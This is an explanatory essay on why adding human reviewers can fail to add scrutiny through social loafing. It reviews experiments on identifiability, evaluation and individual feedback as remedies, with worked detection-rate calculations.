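# Individual accountability and identifiability as remedies for weak checking by multiple reviewers

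## Why can adding reviewers fail to add scrutiny, and what is individual accountability meant to repair?

When two reviewers approve the same document, each may assume that the other has read it closely, so both may sign without reading it carefully themselves. Having two or more people examine the same item for the same faults, at the same time or in sequence, is called a redundant check. Redundant checks are common where missing a fault has serious consequences. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the examples of two radiologists reading one mammogram and two nurses working out one patient's dose. Organisations add the second person to raise the detection rate, the share of real faults that a reviewer or team finds.

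A second reviewer can change how the first one works. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would into the same task done alone. A related term, diffusion of responsibility, describes people feeling less obliged to act when others could act too.

Individual accountability is a common proposal for restoring the lost effort. A hospital, a journal or a software company can make one person responsible for a check, record who made each judgment, or tell reviewers beforehand that they will have to justify their verdicts. The assumption, which is sometimes true, is that reviewers would have found the faults they missed if they had tried harder.

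### What a second reviewer adds on paper

Suppose one careful reviewer finds 80% of the faults in a document. A second reviewer of equal skill, whose misses are independent of the first's, will miss 20% of the remaining 20%, or 4% of the total, so the pair finds 96%. In general, if each reviewer finds a share *p*, two independent reviewers find 1 − (1 − *p*)². Cymek does the same calculation starting from 70% and gets 91% for two people and 97.3% for three, so the third person adds much less than the second.

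Now let each reviewer read less carefully because the other one is there.

| Each reviewer finds | The pair finds | Gain over one careful reviewer at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 16 points |
| 70% | 91% | 11 points |
| 60% | 84% | 4 points |
| 55% | about 80% | none |
| 50% | 75% | a loss of 5 points |

Two reviewers break even with one working alone when each one's detection rate falls to 1 − √(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rate for one reviewer at full effort. If one reviewer alone finds 80%, the break-even rate is about 55%, so loafing has to cut each person's detection rate by almost a third before the second reviewer adds nothing. For better reviewers, a smaller drop is enough. If one alone finds 90%, the pair breaks even at 68% each, a fall of only about a quarter.

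Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argued that free riding can, in theory, leave a system with more redundancy less reliable than one with less. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, made a similar case about security forces, arguing that more guards may produce less security. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that such arguments only prove that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. They don't rule out a substantial benefit from more guards. That seems right, so the question is how much effort people actually withdraw when others share the task.

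### How much effort people withdraw

The classic measurements of social loafing come from *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), in which Latane, Williams and Harkins coined the term while following up Maximilien Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments. Decades earlier, Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, had found that people pulled an average of 63 kg alone, while groups of eight pulled 248 kg together, about half the sum of eight individual pulls. He at first attributed the shortfall to poor coordination, according to Schimmel and Daniel in *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*.

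Latane and colleagues measured noise instead of rope pulling. In their first experiment, eight groups of six male students sat in a soundproofed laboratory and clapped or cheered as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time, sometimes alone and sometimes in twos, fours or sixes. A sound meter placed four metres away recorded the sound pressure. Pairs produced 71% of what their members could produce separately, groups of four 51%, and groups of six 40%.

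Some of that loss has nothing to do with effort, because people who shout together can be slightly out of time or face different ways, so their sound waves partly cancel. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) had already faced the same problem with rope pulling, and solved it by blindfolding people and surrounding them with confederates who only pretended to pull. People who believed that one other person was pulling with them pulled with 90% of their solo force. But confederates who weren't "pulling" stood and watched, so a person who pulled alone also had the largest audience, which might have made him pull harder.

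The second noise experiment separated lost effort from bad coordination. Six groups of six men wore blindfolds and headphones, and on every trial the headphones played a loud recording of six people shouting, so that nobody could hear himself or anyone else. Before each trial, the men heard who was to shout. On some trials, the experimenters switched one man's headset to a separate track. He heard that one other man, or the whole group, would shout with him, while everyone else heard that he would shout alone. In this pseudo-group, he shouted alone but believed he had company. Bad coordination could not lower his output, and the number of people in the room stayed the same, so any drop came from lost effort.

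Men who thought one other person was shouting produced 82% of their solo output, and men who thought five others were shouting produced 74%. In the same experiment, real pairs produced 66% and real groups of six produced 36%. Latane and colleagues concluded that loafing and poor coordination each explained about half of the loss. The split is a little less even within each group size, with loafing accounting for 18 of the 34 percentage points lost in real pairs and 26 of the 64 lost in real groups of six.

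The pseudo-group figures apply better to reviewers, because two people who read a document separately don't have to coordinate their timing. In those figures, effort fell by 18 points with one imagined partner and by only 8 more with the next four. If reviewing follows the same pattern, an organisation should expect the largest drop in effort per reviewer when it goes from one reviewer to two.

The shouting results may not apply to reviewing, because shouting is brief, physical and a bit silly. Each man also shouted both alone and in groups, and Latane and colleagues acknowledged that some may have saved their strength for the solo trials, when they would be scored individually. They cited one study closer to reviewing, in which people who evaluated poems and editorials reported less mental effort as unidentifiable members of a group than as the only evaluator. But reported effort is weak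 evidence about how many faults a reader would have caught.

Still, the shouting figures give a sense of scale. Suppose that an 18% cut in effort also lowers a reviewer's detection rate by 18% (this is a guess, since there is no known way to convert effort in shouting to effort in reading). Each reviewer then finds about 66% of the faults where a solo reviewer would find 80%, and the pair finds 88% instead of the 96% they would find at full effort. Loafing of that size would halve the second reviewer's contribution. Inspection experiments have had mixed results. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports that pairs who expected no individual feedback did no better than one person, whereas Cymek's pairs found more targets than solo inspectors did.

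### Three reasons for a missed fault

Individual accountability is meant to repair low effort, which is one reason that adding reviewers can fail to add scrutiny. A reviewer who skims, skips the appendix or approves the last ten pages without checking them closely can miss a fault that they would have found with more effort.

Limits of attention or skill are a different problem, because they affect even reviewers who try hard. The best-documented case is the search for rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when forbidden items appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%. Trained radiologists and security officers show the same weakness. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. It also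 describes seven changes to the task that Wolfe and colleagues tried as remedies. Having two searchers work together did not help. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also increased false alarms.

Reviewers can also share blind spots. Two auditors who work from the same checklist will both pass a fraud that the checklist doesn't cover. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* therefore warns that two inspections that each find 90% of flaws will together find 99% only if their misses are independent. Suppose two reviewers each find 80% of faults, and half of what each one misses, or 10% of all faults, is invisible to anyone with their training. If their other misses are independent, together they find about 89% of faults, and adding more reviewers with the same training can never raise that above 90%.

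The loafing pair found 88%. A manager who sees only the team's results could not tell the two pairs apart, but the loafing pair needs a reason to work harder, while the other needs a colleague with different training or a better checklist.

Accountability directly affects only effort. A reviewer who knows she will have to answer for her verdict may well read the appendix, but she still won't recognise a lesion that nobody has taught her to see. If she and her colleague hold the same mistaken belief, both can still approve the error. Accountability may also help indirectly if she knows her limits, since she might then ask for training, rest, or a second opinion from another department.

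In practice, effort and attention are hard to separate. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that when radiologists missed a target in a mammogram, they had never searched the relevant area in 24–36% of cases. More searching could catch some of those. In the other 64–76%, the reader had presumably looked in the right area and still not reported the lesion. A more careful reader might catch a few of these, but accountability probably wouldn't recover most of them.

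### What "accountable" means

Experimenters can separately vary several conditions that people often don't distinguish in everyday speech, including identifiability and evaluation potential. A piece of work or a judgment is identifiable if it can be traced to the person who produced it, and initials on a form are enough for that. It has evaluation potential if someone can also compare it with a standard or with other people's output.

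Reviewers are often identifiable without there being a standard to judge their work against. The men in the noise experiments had a sound meter in front of them, but a reviewer who searches a clean document thoroughly and finds nothing leaves the same record as one who never opened it. One way to create a standard is to hide known faults among the real material, as airports do when they insert fake threat images into the X-ray stream.

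Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments or conduct to someone who can reward or punish. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, stress that a person must not only expect an evaluation but also believe that they may have to explain themselves and that consequences may follow. The evaluation need never happen. Some researchers separate accountability from responsibility because a person can feel responsible without an outside audience. Since accountability in this sense is a state of mind, a rule cannot make reviewers more careful if they have never heard of it or don't believe anyone will enforce it.

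Experiments often change identifiability, the expectation of evaluation and the duty to explain all at once. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues asked students to grade their own essays. One group put their first names on the booklet and expected to defend the grades to a graduate student in a ten-minute conversation. The other group used a number of their own choosing and were told that nobody could trace the grades to them. The accountable students graded themselves lower, 6.31 against 6.82 on a nine-point scale, but this comparison couldn't show which of the three factors was responsible. Further experiments pointed to identifiability, which worked by making people expect an evaluation. The studies measured modesty about one's own essay, which is very different from finding faults in someone else's. Still, any workplace that introduces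 several accountability measures together and then sees its numbers improve has the same difficulty telling which one was responsible.

The remedies for weak checking differ in which of these ingredients they supply. Naming an owner makes one identified person responsible for a check or its result, but it doesn't record how thoroughly that person looked, and it might encourage everyone else to relax. Logging each judgment makes every reviewer identifiable. Whether it does more depends on whether anyone compares the log with the actual errors and whether the reviewers expect to hear about the results.

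Telling people in advance that they will have to justify their decisions comes closest to accountability in the full sense. Researchers call accountability pre-decisional when people learn of this duty before they see the evidence or commit to a view, and post-decisional when they learn of it only after committing. According to Hall and colleagues, people who find out late tend to put their energy into defending what they have already done. Even early notice does not guarantee better judgment. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. In his account, the effective forms make people answerable to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and put them under no pressure to justify what they said or did before.

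## Why does being identifiable restore effort?

When people shout in a group, a lazy member escapes blame and an energetic one gets no credit. Latane and colleagues thought this might be why the men in their 1979 noise experiments tried less hard in groups. If so, people should stop loafing once they believe someone is measuring each of them separately, even if they still shout together.

### The cheering experiments

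Williams, Harkins and Latane tested this idea in 1981, in two experiments on cheering. In the first stage of the first experiment, participants cheered alone, in groups of two and six, and in pseudo-groups, and they loafed, as the men had in 1979. The experimenters then told the same people that they could now measure each person's output even in a group, and the loafing disappeared. But everyone went through the two stages in the same order, so practice or guesses about what the experimenters wanted might have contributed.

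The second experiment avoided that problem by giving different instructions to different people. Rauzi (1988) recounts in *The moderating effects of evaluation apprehension and group goals on social loafing* that people who were told they would always be monitored individually made as much noise in groups as they did alone. People who were told they would never be monitored individually made little effort either in groups or alone.

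That last result suggests that working with others is not what lowers effort. In the usual loafing experiment, the experimenter can score each person only on the solo trials, so working alone and being measured go together. When nobody measures them, people slacken even when they work alone. A hospital that compares pairs of readers with a single reader should therefore ask whether anyone scores the single reader. If nobody does, she may already be loafing, which would make the pair look better by comparison than it should.

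### A name without a standard

In the cheering experiments, people who were identifiable could also be evaluated, because a sound meter scored everyone in the same units. Harkins and Jackson separated the two in 1985. They asked people to list as many uses as they could for an object. Some participants believed the experimenters could trace each list to its writer, while others believed the lists would be pooled. The experimenters also varied whether co-workers had the same object. Twelve uses for a brick is a better score than a co-worker's eight for a brick, but there is no way to tell how it compares with eight for a candle.

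People whose lists could be traced to them worked harder than people whose lists were pooled, but only if everyone had the same object. When co-workers had different objects, people loafed even though the experimenters knew who had written each list.

Initials on a form identify each reviewer, but they don't by themselves make the reviewers' work comparable. If two reviewers each initial a different contract, and one reports nine faults and the other four, the difference may come entirely from the contracts. A redundant check makes comparison easier because both reviewers examine the same item. If one finds nine real faults and the other finds only four of those nine, anyone who compares the two lists can see the five misses. The comparison won't reveal faults that both reviewers missed, and it becomes impossible if the organisation merges the lists first or lets the second reviewer work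 from the first one's marked-up copy.

People often perform better when others are present, an effect called social facilitation, which seems to contradict social loafing. In 1987, Harkins varied whether people worked alone or next to someone else, and separately whether anyone could evaluate their output. According to Rauzi, people did better when someone could evaluate them, even when the number of workers stayed the same. Pairs also did better than people working alone, which is the opposite of loafing. So a colleague's presence may help a little, while pooling everyone's output reduces effort. It's less clear that this applies to reviewers who never sit in the same room.

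### Who has to do the evaluating?

The evaluator can be the person doing the work, rather than a boss or an experimenter. Szymanski and Harkins reported in 1987 that people stopped loafing when they could compare their own output with a social standard, meaning how well other people had done, even though the experimenter could not evaluate them. In 1988 they reported that the chance to judge oneself against an objective standard was also enough to motivate people.

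In 1989, Harkins and Szymanski pointed out that participants in loafing studies have no way to judge how good their group's work is. When the two researchers gave groups a standard for judging their joint performance, the loafing effect disappeared in both experiments.

One of those experiments used a maximising task, where the aim is to produce as much as possible, and the other used an optimising task. Rauzi, following the psychologist Ivan Steiner, describes optimising tasks as those where precision, accuracy and quality matter. Reviewing is also an optimising task, because a reviewer who flags every line doesn't help anyone. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, lists both the 1988 and the 1989 studies among those that used visual vigilance tasks, in which people watch for signals. These tasks are much closer to inspection than shouting is, but simpler than the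 redundant monitoring tasks that later researchers built to imitate real control rooms.

These results suggest a remedy that doesn't depend on names. An organisation could plant ten known errors in a batch of documents, announce this beforehand, and afterwards tell each pair of reviewers how many they found between them. Nobody would need to know which reviewer found which error. If group standards work for document review as they did in the laboratory, reviewers should try harder when they expect that score. The organisation couldn't see which reviewer needs help, but it would avoid some of the resentment that individual scores can cause.

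### The Collective Effort Model

Karau and Williams drew these findings together in 1993 in their Collective Effort Model, which builds on the expectancy theory of motivation. In the model, people's effort depends on how much they expect it to improve performance (expectancy), how much they expect that performance to lead to an outcome (instrumentality), and how much they value the outcome.

Expectancy is the belief that trying harder will improve one's own performance. A reviewer who has never seen a forged invoice may doubt that another hour of reading would help her spot one, so she may stop reading.

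Instrumentality is the belief that better performance will lead to some outcome. A person working alone only has to believe that her own performance leads to the outcome. In a group, she has to believe that her performance improves the group's performance, that the group's performance produces a result, and that the result brings her something. She may doubt any of these links, for example because she thinks her colleague will catch every error or because management ignores the team's reports.

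The value of the outcome is how much she cares about what she gets, which could be money, praise, self-respect or the knowledge that a patient received the right dose. Expectancy theorists usually multiply the terms, so if one is close to zero, effort will be low however high the others are.

Identifiability restores effort mainly by raising instrumentality. If someone can trace and judge a reviewer's work, her performance directly affects her own reputation, whatever the group's result. Identifiability can't raise expectancy much, because it adds no skill. This effect on reputation also matters little to a reviewer who doesn't care what the evaluator thinks of her.

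When a check is redundant, a reviewer's extra effort adds less to what the group finds. Suppose a reviewer finds 60% of faults when she skims and 80% when she reads carefully. If she works alone, careful reading raises the detection rate by 20 points. If she works with a colleague who finds 80% of faults, and whose misses are independent of hers, the pair finds 92% when she skims and 96% when she reads carefully, so careful reading adds only 4 points. If the colleague finds 95%, it adds 1 point. In general, when a colleague finds a share *q* of the faults, each point that a reviewer adds to her own detection rate adds 1 − *q* points to the pair's.

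If anyone scores her individually, that score still goes up by the full 20 points. This is a good reason to expect individual evaluation to restore effort where the team's result doesn't reward it.

A reviewer has much less reason to try when she and a colleague sign a joint verdict. Suppose the organisation looks up the reviewers' names only when a fault has got past both of them. Working alone, she would be blamed for 40% of faults if she skimmed and 20% if she read carefully. With a colleague who catches 80% of faults, those figures fall to 8% and 4%. Her signature identifies her, but her colleague catches most of the faults she would otherwise be blamed for missing.

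### What the 1993 meta-analysis found

Karau and Williams also pooled the results of 78 earlier studies in a meta-analysis. On average, people working collectively put in less effort than people working individually, by 0.44 of a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect. If effort follows a bell curve, the average person working collectively tried less hard than about two-thirds of the people working individually.

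The size of the effect varied a lot, and evaluation potential was one of the strongest moderators (factors that make an effect larger or smaller). People loafed less when they could be evaluated to the same extent in a group as alone. The other especially strong moderators were how well people expected their co-workers to perform, how meaningful they found the task, and culture. Schimmel and Daniel cite Earley's 1989 comparison of the United States and China, in which people from collectivist cultures loafed less.

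A meta-analysis alone can't establish that evaluation potential caused the difference, because studies that allowed evaluation may have differed from the others in many other ways. The cheering and object-use experiments are better evidence of causation, since the experimenters changed what people believed about evaluation and measured their effort. The meta-analysis adds some assurance that loafing wasn't limited to a few tasks.

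### When an identified reviewer still loafs

A reviewer can know that her work is traceable and still think it unnecessary. Kerr and Bruun (1983) called this dispensability. In their experiments, less able members slackened when only the group's best score counted towards success, and more able members slackened when only the worst score counted. Both did so even though the experimenters could identify each person's performance.

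In a redundant check, one reviewer's catch is usually enough, as in the groups where the best score counted. If the pattern carries over, the less able reviewer will reduce their effort more. A trainee who reads scans alongside a famous specialist might reasonably think she is there to learn, or to fill in the second box on the form.

She may also be overestimating her colleague. If the specialist is skimming too, and finds only 60% of the faults, the trainee could raise the pair's detection rate from 84% to 92% by reading carefully. That 8-point gain is twice what she would add if the specialist found 80%. Each reviewer can excuse her skimming by assuming that the other is being careful, and neither can tell from the finished paperwork that she is wrong.

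Shepperd's review covers dispensability as well as loafing. He groups the reasons for low effort into three categories and matches each with a type of remedy. The last column of the table below applies his scheme to identifiability.

| Why people hold back | Shepperd's remedy | What identifiability can do |
|---|---|---|
| The result seems unimportant, or hard work goes unnoticed and unrewarded | Provide incentives for contributing | Helps if someone evaluates the work |
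| Their own effort seems unnecessary | Make each contribution indispensable | Little |
| The effort costs too much, or others are taking advantage of it | Lower the cost of contributing | Could help or hurt |

The last row includes the sucker effect, which means holding back so that others can't take advantage of one's work. Shepperd describes a 1983 experiment by Kerr in which people pumped air to reach a set target. People eased off when a capable partner worked hard, since the partner could reach the target for them, but also when a capable partner was visibly slacking. People who worked individually next to a capable slacker tried as hard as those in the control condition, so people with a slacking partner were objecting to carrying someone who shared the credit, not just copying a bad example.

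Showing everyone's records to everyone might also reduce effort. If a conscientious reviewer sees in a log that her partner approves forty-page reports in ninety seconds, she might decide to do the same. Jackson and Harkins found something like this in 1985, when they led people to believe that an equally able partner intended either to shout as hard as possible or hardly to try. People matched the effort they expected from their partner, and those who expected little effort shouted less even when they shouted alone.

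The meta-analysis found instead that people loafed less when they expected their co-workers to perform poorly. Both results could be right if people's reactions depend on the stakes. Few participants in a shouting experiment care how much noise the group makes, so fairness may matter more to them. A nurse who sees that a colleague has rushed through a dose calculation has a strong reason to do it properly herself. An organisation that wants the benefit of individual records without the risk could show them only to a supervisor.

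### Making each contribution count

Identifying people does little for those who feel dispensable, so some researchers have changed the task instead. Harkins and Petty (1982), who also used a vigilance task, found in four experiments that people didn't loaf when they were led to believe that their work was difficult or their contribution was unique, even though nobody could identify what they had done. Zaccaro (1984) found that people didn't loaf at folding paper "moon tents" if they had heard that the task was important and could benefit them personally. But Robbins (1995) found loafing even on thought-provoking tasks that let people contribute something unique.

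The obvious way to make each reviewer's contribution unique is to split the document in half. Each reviewer then knows that nobody else will read her pages, but this also means that nobody will catch the faults she misses. Splitting the work can therefore stop the loafing and still leave more faults in the document. If each reviewer finds 80% of the faults in her own half, the pair finds 80% overall. Two reviewers who loaf, but who each read the whole document and find 60% of the faults, would together find 84% if their misses were independent.

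A better compromise might be for both reviewers to read everything, with one mainly responsible for, say, the figures and the other for the legal wording. Each would have something of her own to find and still have some chance of catching what the other missed. This gives up some redundancy, so whether it finds more faults depends on how much attention each reviewer has left for the other's speciality.

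### From students to reviewers

Most of this evidence comes from students doing short, simple tasks. Shepperd acknowledges that the groups in such experiments are groups only in a minimal sense. Their members have no history together, can barely communicate, and don't expect to meet again. Colleagues who review together for years can get to know each other's habits, return favours and hold grudges. Those relationships might reduce loafing, or they might lead reviewers to tacitly agree to skip parts of the document, such as the appendix.

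Shepperd also doubts that participants take the instructions literally. When experimenters ask for as much noise or as many uses as possible, he suspects that participants do just enough to satisfy the experimenter. Identified reviewers could do the same, working out what their manager considers enough and stopping there. If the manager only checks whether the form is complete, evaluation would then encourage reviewers to complete the form.

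It can be hard to make people feel evaluated, even in the laboratory. In Rauzi's experiment, 80 undergraduates worked in groups of four and listed uses for common objects. Either a group goal or the prospect of evaluation was enough to raise output above that of a condition meant to reproduce loafing. But Rauzi questioned whether the participants had felt apprehensive about evaluation, and whether any of them had loafed.

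A little evidence comes from people doing something they had trained for. *Don't Bring Me Down* describes a 1989 study in which Williams and three colleagues divided 16 Ohio State University swimmers into four teams. They made individual lap times highly identifiable for two teams and much less so for the other two. Swimmers with less identifiable times were slower in relays than in individual races, while those with highly identifiable times were faster in relays. Competitive swimmers presumably care about swimming, so loafing isn't confined to pointless tasks. But the sample was very small, and lap times are about as easy to measure as any human performance.

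Faults are much harder to count than laps, and reporting more of them isn't always better. A swimmer has to swim faster to get a better time, but a reviewer who wants to look diligent can either search harder or report suspicions she would otherwise have dismissed. Some of those suspicions will turn out to be real faults, and colleagues will spend time on the rest.

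## Does tracking each person restore detection when two people check the same thing?

Researchers who simulate a control room can easily count missed faults because they decide when the machinery fails. Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technische Universität Berlin, used this approach in two experiments, published in 2018 as *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. Participants handled several tasks at once, including monitoring and cross-checking an automated system. Some monitored it alone, while others shared the monitoring with a partner and were told that only the team's performance would count. A third group also had partners but expected individual feedback after the experiment.

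Members of pairs that expected only a team score made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. Even when Cymek combined the two members' detections, these pairs did no better than one person. Pair members who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and their pairs did better than one person.

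This is the most direct evidence that tracking individuals can restore detection, because it measures failures found and not just effort. Participants received no feedback while monitoring, so merely expecting it must have made the difference.

Cymek also divided only the people working in pairs by whether they expected individual feedback. The cheering experiments suggest that feedback might make a lone operator more careful too, so a plant can't use the 2018 results to choose between a tracked pair and a tracked individual.

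An earlier study, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), tested the same remedy with 46 people doing a similar set of tasks from a simulated chemical plant. Those who believed that a crewmate was monitoring in parallel cross-checked less than those who worked alone, and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. Telling people that the experimenters would track their individual monitoring and report it back to them reduced the problem. The two studies agree, but they come from the same circle of Berlin researchers, so a replication elsewhere would be useful.

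### When a 25% loss cancels out the second person

Solo operators would have to be very good for a 25% loss to explain why the untracked pairs did no better than one person. Let *s* be the share of failures that one person finds alone. If each member of a pair independently finds 0.75*s*, together they find 1.5*s* − 0.5625*s*², which is more than *s* unless *s* is at least 8/9, or about 89%.

| One person alone finds | Each untracked partner finds | The untracked pair finds | The pair would find at full effort |
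|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 51% | 64% |
| 60% | 45% | 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 60% | 84% | 96% |
| 89% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 95% | 71% | 92% | nearly 100% |

An independent pair whose members are both loafing should still beat one person below 89%, but above that it does worse. In every row, restoring both people to full effort would add between 8 and 14 percentage points, so tracking could be worthwhile even where the untracked pair already beats one person.

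Loafing alone can explain why teams had no advantage in 2018 if the solo operators caught about nine failures in ten. If they caught fewer, something else must have held the pairs back. A rate that high is possible, since solo operators in the earlier studies performed so close to the maximum that it was difficult to compare them fairly with teams (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, 2016).

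Partners may have missed the same failures. Two people who monitor at the same time may be busy at the same moments, and the same dependable machine may have made them both complacent. In the 80% row of the table, independent partners both miss 16% of failures. If they both miss 20% instead, the pair finds 80% and loses its advantage. A correlation of only about 0.17 between their misses would cause this.

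The other possibility is low statistical power, with too few participants to reliably detect a modest benefit such as a gain of four points. Readers may then take "not significantly better" to mean "no better".

### What the cross-check counts show

The 2016 experiment by Cymek and colleagues gives enough detail to test whether these explanations hold for checking, but not for detection. Thirty-six people, all but one of them students, worked for about 48 minutes in a simulated control room. They did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change coolant, and monitored an automated system. On each of 144 trials, the system displayed the state of a reaction chamber and what it was about to do. To verify this, participants had to click two buttons that revealed the raw data. If they didn't start checking within five seconds, the chamber disappeared.

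People working alone fully checked an average of 112.28 trials, or 78%. Those who thought a partner was checking too averaged 84.56, or 59%, again about 25% fewer. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), and whether people thought they had a partner accounted for about 13% of the variation between them.

The researchers then counted a trial as checked if either member of a pair had checked it. By this measure, pairs checked 125 trials (87%), almost 13 more than solo operators. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.18), and whether people worked alone or in a pair accounted for only 5% of the variation. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing could largely cancel out the benefit of redundancy.

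A more favourable reading is also possible. Two independent people who each check 59% of trials should together cover about 83%, or roughly 120 trials. The actual pairs covered 125, so there is no sign that partners were skipping the same trials. Low power looks like a better explanation. Calculated from the published test, the true difference between pairs and individuals could plausibly be anywhere from 6 fewer trials for pairs to 31 more. Two independent people at full effort would have covered about 137 trials, 25 more than one person, so the experiment couldn't rule out even a gain of that size.

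The real uncertainty is probably even larger. The published test treats the data as 36 separate scores, but there were only 36 people and the researchers combined some of them into pairs, which leaves fewer than 36 scores. The test seems to have counted each pair twice.

More worryingly, solo operators checked slightly more as the session went on, while people with partners checked slightly less. Pairs were ahead during the first two four-minute blocks, but most of their advantage then disappeared. Asking participants about their motivation wouldn't have revealed the problem, because people with partners reported about as much as people working alone. They did feel less sole responsibility for the monitoring, with a median rating of 1.5 on a four-point scale, compared with 4 for people working alone.

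### When the second checker can see the first one's work

The people in these experiments monitored at the same time, but in many workplaces the second reviewer starts after the first has finished and may see what the first one found. In *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997), Conte and Jacobs examined how a person's position in such a sequence affects the work. According to Cymek, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors. They didn't reduce their effort after a less reliable colleague.

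Cymek and Dietrich Manzey found a similar pattern in 2022, in two experiments on a chemical quality-control task that people performed alongside two other tasks. When second checkers couldn't see the first checkers' verdicts, neither group loafed. When second checkers could see the verdicts, which were almost always right, they checked much less than people working alone and missed more defects. They didn't put the saved effort into their other tasks. First checkers kept up their effort, perhaps because they knew a colleague would see their verdicts. Cymek reports that pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

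A second checker who relies on a colleague who almost never errs may miss the mistake he makes one day when he is tired or distracted. A colleague's reputation may affect second checkers less than how well they see him perform. Cymek describes an ultrasonic-testing study in which some second inspectors were told that their colleague was highly experienced. They found as many flaws as inspectors who weren't told this, possibly because they could see that the colleague had caught only 66% of the flaws.

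In 2024, Cymek tested whether people would loaf when they had nothing else to do. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E among letter Fs and visual noise. They moved a small window over each blurred image to sharpen it, so the computer could record how much they had uncovered. Only a tenth of the images contained a target, and participants saw a coloured frame meant to hurry them.

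The first experiment compared 20 people working alone with 40 who believed that they were the first or second inspector in a team. The second inspectors saw none of the first inspectors' marks. Everyone in a team was told that only the team's combined performance would be evaluated. A similar instruction had led to loafing in 2018, but this time it didn't. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets, first inspectors 50% and second inspectors 46%, and the differences were not significant. Together, the pairs found 71%, while two people working independently at the solo rate would find about 64%. The pairs also made more false alarms, 3.0 across the 320 images compared with 1.6 for solo inspectors.

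In that setting, working in pairs hadn't reduced effort, so individual tracking had none to restore. Tracking might still have raised everyone's effort above the solo level, but the experiment didn't test this. The solo detection rate was also low, so a second person could help a lot. Even if each partner had found 25% fewer targets than a solo inspector, two partners working independently would together have found 51% of the targets.

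In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks correctly identified every target in the first three-quarters of the session and missed all nine in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, significantly less than first inspectors (8.9 seconds) but not significantly less than people working alone (7.6 seconds). They found an average of 3.05 of the nine unmarked targets, while solo inspectors found 3.21.

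First inspectors spent 17% longer on each image than solo inspectors did, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). They knew that their marks would go to a colleague, so passing on individual results may be a form of tracking. If so, tracking may increase false alarms as well as improve searching. First inspectors averaged 3.8 false alarms, compared with 1.6 for solo inspectors, although this difference could also be due to chance.

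Cymek suggests that people loafed less in 2024 because they weren't doing other tasks at the same time. That is plausible, but the experiments differed in several other ways. For example, partners monitored in parallel in 2018, whereas in 2024 they believed they were working in sequence. Finding out which difference mattered would require running the same task with and without competing work.

### Looking without seeing

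Time spent, clicks and area uncovered are useful measures only if they fall when people pay less attention. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports a case in which people apparently paid less attention without these measures falling. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other received boards with red marks from a robotic arm called Panda, which only appeared to inspect them.

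Panda's marks were correct and complete for the first three-quarters of the task, but it missed five defects in the last quarter. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of these five (85%), while Panda's partners found 3.30 (66%). This is a relative loss of 22%, close to the 25% loss in the 2018 experiments.

Yet both groups had uncovered around 90% of each board, spent similar time searching, and reported similar effort and responsibility. The researchers suggest that Panda's partners kept moving the mouse over the boards but thought less about what it revealed. They cite a 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people working with an automated assistant opened the information they needed to spot an error, missed the error, and afterwards had no idea what the information had been.

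The reported *p*-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The formal comparisons of time and area also left out the last quarter, when Panda missed the five defects. Some of the difference might come from practice, because people working alone had spent most of the session finding defects themselves, while Panda's partners had mostly looked at defects that were already marked. No group had human partners, so it's also hard to say how much the robot mattered.

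Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who tracks reviewers through activity logs. A manager who saw only how long these inspectors searched and how much of each board they uncovered would have rated both groups equally careful, but one group missed more than twice as many of the five defects (1.70 per person against 0.77).

Logs are more useful when people can't do the check without opening something. In the 2016 control room, operators couldn't verify the automation's diagnosis without clicking on the raw data, so a log of clicks could show that someone had skipped the check. It couldn't confirm that an operator who clicked had paid attention to the data.

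Participants in the 2018 study expected feedback on their individual performance, in a task where the experimenters knew about every failure. Feedback on pages opened or minutes spent would therefore not reproduce that remedy. Scoring detection requires quite a lot of planted faults. With only five, a person who normally catches 89% of faults would find them all a little more than half the time, but a person who normally catches 67% would also do so about one time in eight.

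### Separate verdicts or a joint one

Having partners check separately before they compare results also keeps each person's contribution visible. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to identify misrouted trains during a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People also did better when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse and combine it. Interruptions were not measurably associated with performance.

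The result fits the idea that separate verdicts discourage loafing, but there are other explanations. Partners who work together can talk each other out of a correct answer, or the less confident partner can defer to the other. Independent checking prevents both, even if nobody traces a verdict to the person who gave it. To isolate the effect of tracking, researchers would have to keep the partners separate and vary only whether they expect individual scores. Comparing two kinds of pair also can't show whether either does better than one person checking alone.

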